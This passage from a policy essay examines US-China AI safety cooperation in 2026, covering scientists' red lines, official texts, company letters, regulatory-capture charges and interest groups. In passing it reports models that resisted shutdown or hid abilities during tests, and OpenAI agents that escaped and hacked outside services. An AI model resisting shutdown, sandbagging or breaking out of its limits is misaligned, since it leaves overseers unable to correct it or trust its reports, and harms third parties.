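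The London statement, reproduced in full in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), is more modest. It focuses on attackers outside government, such as terrorists and criminals, and gives the United States and China a particular duty to coordinate against them. Governments and developers would agree on the levels of hacking ability at which a model must be tested and its release delayed, and would write those levels into a binding legal agreement.

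The statement also acknowledges that some leading systems can already carry out attacks that once took specialists weeks. That is close to what the fourth red line was meant to prevent, so the scientists now want to slow the spread of an ability that already exists. Rivals can accept this goal more easily because it presents the danger as coming from third parties. It also leaves both governments free to build such systems themselves.

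### Traces in official texts

No government has adopted the Beijing list, but some Chinese official language is close to it. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 to "forestall loss of control". It also quotes a framework published that September by TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI. The framework discusses AI that improves itself and lists deception among the risks. However, it says only that the speed and direction of AI's development demand "attention and vigilance", whereas the Beijing list would forbid self-improvement without human approval.

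MIRI, an American research institute, campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, so it had reason to collect the most encouraging statements. Its memo does not show that the dialogues influenced any of those statements. TC260's framework also covers industry reports of models that resisted shutdown or hid their abilities during tests, so TC260 could have learned of these dangers without the scientists' help.

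The influence of joint science was clearer in May 2026. aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, describes an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. The essay cited the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, as evidence that AI is advancing quickly and poses global risks. This is how an epistemic community is supposed to work, with shared findings entering the advice that officials read. However, the essay used the findings to support joint leadership by China and the United States and did not propose a capability limit.

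In a similar coincidence on the American side, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a month after the London meeting that talks with China would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". He may have heard the scientists' argument, but his government had its own reasons for alarm. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), fear of cyberattacks pushed the Trump administration to improvise regulation of new models twice that summer.

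### Company staff and their chief executives

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the first day's list of 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed. According to The Decoder, the letter is a request for the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research if that becomes necessary, not a call for a pause. The signatories want this support because every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone.

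A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed the escape in which its agents hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He paused model training at OpenAI and later said the world might need to pace AI development.

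Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed it within nine hours. These executives have excellent access to American leaders. Altman had already talked with the White House about building the tools for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

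They have no comparable allies in China. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists only American employers, apart from one in London, and staff at Chinese developers appear to have published no similar letter. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance run from a government research institute. Those commitments cover testing and safeguards rather than the pace of development.

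The closest thing to a joint appeal by industry staff came in September 2025, when a group of signatories asked governments to agree on AI red lines by the end of 2026, a deadline that governments are about to miss. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* reports that the signatories included current or former employees of Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company Baidu.

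### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies bend regulation to their own advantage, often to keep out smaller competitors. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that in October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". After the September essay, Sacks challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said a refusal would prove him right.

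Critics with very different politics share his suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. In China, Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) accuses the companies of trying to protect their market dominance while continuing to expand their computing power and launch new models.

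In an earlier round of the dispute, Amodei replied that everything depends on what a regulation contains, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies (Fortune, 2026). The companies have also partly met Sacks's challenge. Anthropic postponed training its next model, and Altman said OpenAI had slowed its internal work and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Outsiders cannot easily check how much either delay hurt the company, and a company about to sell shares also benefits from looking responsible.

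These companies could still be a force for spillover while acting out of self-interest, since Haas expected groups to support integration because they benefited from it. Their demand for American rules is the greater obstacle. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows, and he wants tighter export controls to preserve that lead. Unlike the German steelmakers, who wanted to share a common market with their foreign competitors, American AI companies mostly want their own government to hold foreign competitors back while it slows American companies down.

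### Voters, insurers and companies under attack

American voters have become a serious source of pressure. Berkowitz describes unpopular data centres, widespread fear of disaster and legislators who realised, 51 days before the midterm elections, that they could win support by cracking down on AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of American adults already wanted rules for AI safety and data security, even if these slowed development.

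The Chinese public seems more optimistic about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of respondents in China thought that AI products and services brought more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than the general population, and someone who likes AI products may still want limits on them. But the result gives Chinese leaders little reason to fear a public revolt against AI. American voters who worry about AI also make mostly domestic demands, such as asking a local council to block a data centre, which doesn't require an agreement with Beijing.

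Insurers may have reason to press for a common limit, because they pay for accidents and already share large risks across borders, but they can also protect themselves by refusing to cover AI. A single flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, the kind of loss insurers find hardest to cover. In late 2025 several American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude losses caused by AI from their policies. A steelworks in the 1950s, by contrast, could not avoid using the railways, so it had to press for common freight rates.

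Hospitals, banks and power companies cannot avoid AI-enabled attacks so easily. They would gain if developers in both countries delayed a dangerous model until defenders had repaired the flaws it could exploit. The London statement recommends giving trusted defenders early access to such models for this purpose. But early access also gives those companies a reason to want the strongest model to exist, provided they receive it first. American and Chinese banks may face the same criminals, but a joint lobby is unlikely because each has to worry that the other country's government is also attacking it.

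### How Chinese experts reach their government

Chinese associations cannot campaign against their government or join foreigners in doing so, which removes the channel Haas considered most important. Experts can reach officials more directly. On the second day of the Beijing meeting in 2024, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

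Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who also took part in Beijing, now help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association. China Focus points out that the association includes two agencies with direct government ties. These ties give its members more influence at home, but also make foreign colleagues wonder whether they are hearing a scientist's opinion or the government's. American researchers can say what they like but seldom reach the people who write policy on China.

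The experts closest to Chinese policy have mostly asked for practical arrangements. Before the May summit, Xiao Qian, of a security studies centre at Tsinghua, called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and recommended shared terms, exchanges on testing and a way to communicate about incidents. The two governments agreed on an incident channel four months later. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also favoured incident reporting, but wrote that China would not accept risk assessment systems defined by the United States alone.

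Some experts with good access to government oppose a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said, "Development is paramount". Kanchwala, in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, reports that another speaker, Gong Ke, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful figures with vested interests. Gong supported mandatory incident reporting, though, and Gao would restrict systems that can rewrite their own goals or go beyond their design limits, which is close to the first red line. Chinese advisers may therefore accept a ban on one dangerous ability more readily than a general limit on the pace of development, which they associate with American companies trying to stay ahead.

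### Groups that gain from racing

The groups that profit from faster AI development have clearer interests and more money than those that might press for limits. Suppose that slowing AI would cost one chip maker $10 billion and spare the roughly 330 million people in the United States $40 billion in damage. The public would gain four times as much as the company lost, but each person would gain only about $120. The company could sensibly spend millions on lobbyists, while few individuals would take an afternoon to write to Congress. The economist Mancur Olson used this kind of reasoning to explain why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large ones.

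Investors have already acted on such interests. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. OpenAI has endorsed tools for slowing AI while its president finances opponents of regulation, so the company is hard to place in either camp.

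Chip makers have the strongest commercial interest in good relations between the two countries. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, lobbied for permission to sell better chips to China, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200. Nvidia resembles Haas's steelmakers more than any safety group does, because export controls reduce its sales and it has the president's attention. Yet cooperation on Nvidia's terms would help both countries train stronger models. Chinese chip makers, by contrast, benefit from American export controls, which protect them from a superior competitor.

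Defence contractors gain from the rivalry itself, and AI developers are now among them. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Companies that sell to armed forces can still support safety tests, but they have less reason to welcome limits that would reduce military demand.

These groups can also argue that limits would help a foreign rival, an argument politicians readily accept. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cites a Reuters report that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, rejected any moratorium on the grounds that the United States would lose its edge over China. A Chinese company can make the same argument to Beijing about the United States.

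### Whether cooperation changed anyone's mind

The scientific dialogues seem mainly to have brought together people who were already worried. Bengio and Hinton both began warning publicly about advanced AI in the spring of 2023, months before the first meeting. The same people also appear repeatedly. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists all four founders of IDAIS, along with Xue Lan, on the 14-member steering committee for the document's second version.

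The company leaders had also expressed concern about AI years earlier. In 2023, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and Musk signed a call for a six-month pause. They then spent three years racing each other. Altman's account suggests that the July security breach did more than any meeting to change what he was willing to do. This is closer to Schmitter's model, in which a crisis makes participants reconsider, than to a gradual change through working together.

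The dialogues may still have affected how people understood that crisis. Zhang Hongjiang, a Chinese investor who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, took part in the 2024 meeting that produced the red lines. In September 2026 he told Yicai Global, in *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*, that OpenAI's escaped agents might have crossed some of them. He wanted developers to put more effort into testing models than into making them more capable, and said that national interests "must yield" when humanity's survival is at risk. Of the Chinese participants who have spoken publicly, he comes closest to asking for restraint on both sides, but he spoke as a private investor at a forum in Singapore and proposed no specific limit for Beijing to adopt.
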